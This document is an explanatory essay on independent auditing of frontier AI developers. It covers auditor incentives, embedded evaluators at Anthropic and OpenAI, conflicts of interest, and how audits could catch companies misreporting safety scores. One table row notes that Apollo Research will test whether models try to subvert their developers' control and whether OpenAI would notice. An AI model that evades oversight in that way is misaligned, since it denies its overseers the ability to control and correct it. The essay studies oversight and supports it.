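A government that wants thorough audits might pay auditors a bonus for each company they catch behaving unsafely. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models why this can fail. Auditors choose between high-quality audits, which cost more than clients will pay, and low-quality audits, which detect nothing. AI companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide how safe to be. Once good auditors are common, companies behave safely, so the auditors catch nobody, earn no bonuses and return to low-quality audits. Bova calls these bonuses "adversarial incentives" and recommends "vigilant" ones, under which the government pays every auditor unless it finds evidence that the auditor missed unsafe conduct it should have detected.

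In an example with invented numbers, a good audit costs $1 million more than a bad one. Under a $5 million bonus for each catch, a good auditor whose client is honest loses that $1 million because there is nothing to catch. Suppose the government instead pays $5 million for every audit and withholds it when a later check exposes a miss. If bad auditors' clients mislead and the check exposes 30% of those cases, a bad auditor loses $1.5 million on average, which is more than the $1 million saved, so the good audit is more profitable. This scheme resembles the remedy for lazy inspectors suggested earlier, and it depends on the government being able to make the later check. Bova notes that governments would need a strong capacity of their own to monitor the market.

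The model contains 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, but incentives for auditors do less good when about ten companies dominate the market. Frontier development is at least that concentrated. Companies in the model also know an audit's quality in advance, while a real developer might learn it only after choosing how to test. If the risks from AI are lower than people fear, better audits slow companies down for little benefit.

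Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the next, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the organisation as a whole. To keep auditors independent, they propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to audit the auditors, like the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron. Several contributors work for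 organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. These contributors would gain from the demand, but they also know from experience what access an audit needs.

A company can also audit itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that reports directly to the board and has wide access to records. Such a department could catch a manager who misreports a score without the board's knowledge. It would help much less if the board itself wanted the score misreported, and a regulator would learn of the problem only if the company reported it.

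### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On 29 September both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

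Anthropic first announced an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, so the auditor in the example, at $10 million per report, would be a modest expense for the industry.

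The terms of publication caused more trouble. According to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on 5 October, weeks after promising the opposite, both developers were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

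On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish on the company's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it may say so publicly without revealing the content. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

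OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Four organisations will take part:

| Organisation | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
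| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training and finding faults by examining models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says assessors will get some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four firms seem able to talk to employees (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask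 to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

Apollo's terms show how such limits affect detection. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. A tester who knows that a manager ordered weak prompts would therefore have to tell the assessors with the company's knowledge, and if no document recorded the order, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could still alert readers by reporting that OpenAI had declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits it works under an essential part of the agreement.

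For detecting misreporting, what evaluators are assigned to check matters more than how much access they have. None of the four assignments is to check the scores in OpenAI's system cards against its logs. The blogger thezvi, who welcomes the pilots, adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A developer in that position would be about as likely as before to be punished for shading a biology score. METR's mandate at Anthropic is broad enough to cover such a score, but six people cannot check everything, and METR would have to choose to look at it.

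According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Such examiners can still miss problems. In 2012 about 110 examiners from two American regulators worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none worked in the unit whose London trades lost the bank more than $6 billion. Those examiners also had legal authority, whereas evaluators in a voluntary arrangement know that the developer can decline to renew it.

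### Money, secrets and scarce staff

Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the same client, so an honest audit put both at risk. Congress later barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. AI evaluators face the same conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

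METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the developer to give it access. Gujarat's remedy would deal with both problems. Developers would pay a levy into a central fund. A public body would choose and pay the auditor, then have another team repeat part of the work. If ten reports a year each needed a $10 million audit, and one in five audits were repeated at the same price, the fund would need $120 million a year.

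Secrecy is a real objection, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, but it is also convenient for developers. One person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what a developer calls a trade secret can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. An audit of reporting can avoid much of this conflict. To check that a published score matches the test logs, an auditor needs the prompts, the number of attempts, the results and the model version, but not the details of how the model was trained. If the developer objects even to that, the auditor could work on the company's premises and take away only a conclusion.

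The shortage of qualified people will take longer to fix. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, their three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than humans. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a Mother Jones article, uses this to question how complete such reviews can be. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. Independence rules make the shortage worse. The developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would prevent leaks but would require five separate teams for five developers.

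Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a four-month assessment like Apollo's can still be under way when the next model is released. They rate audits of the models themselves as the most expensive kind, because they need scarce specialists, and the quickest to go out of date, because models keep changing. Audits of how a company makes decisions cost less and stay valid for longer.

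Part of checking a report is cheaper because it doesn't require an AI specialist. A trained auditor without a background in AI research could compare a system card with the logs, count the runs that the developer left out and ask who approved the final figures. These checks would expose invented results, selective reporting and swapped model versions. They would not reveal that the testers had written poor prompts on purpose, since the logs would match the published score. Only a specialist who can get a higher score from the same model, or an employee who remembers the instruction to write poor prompts, could reveal that.
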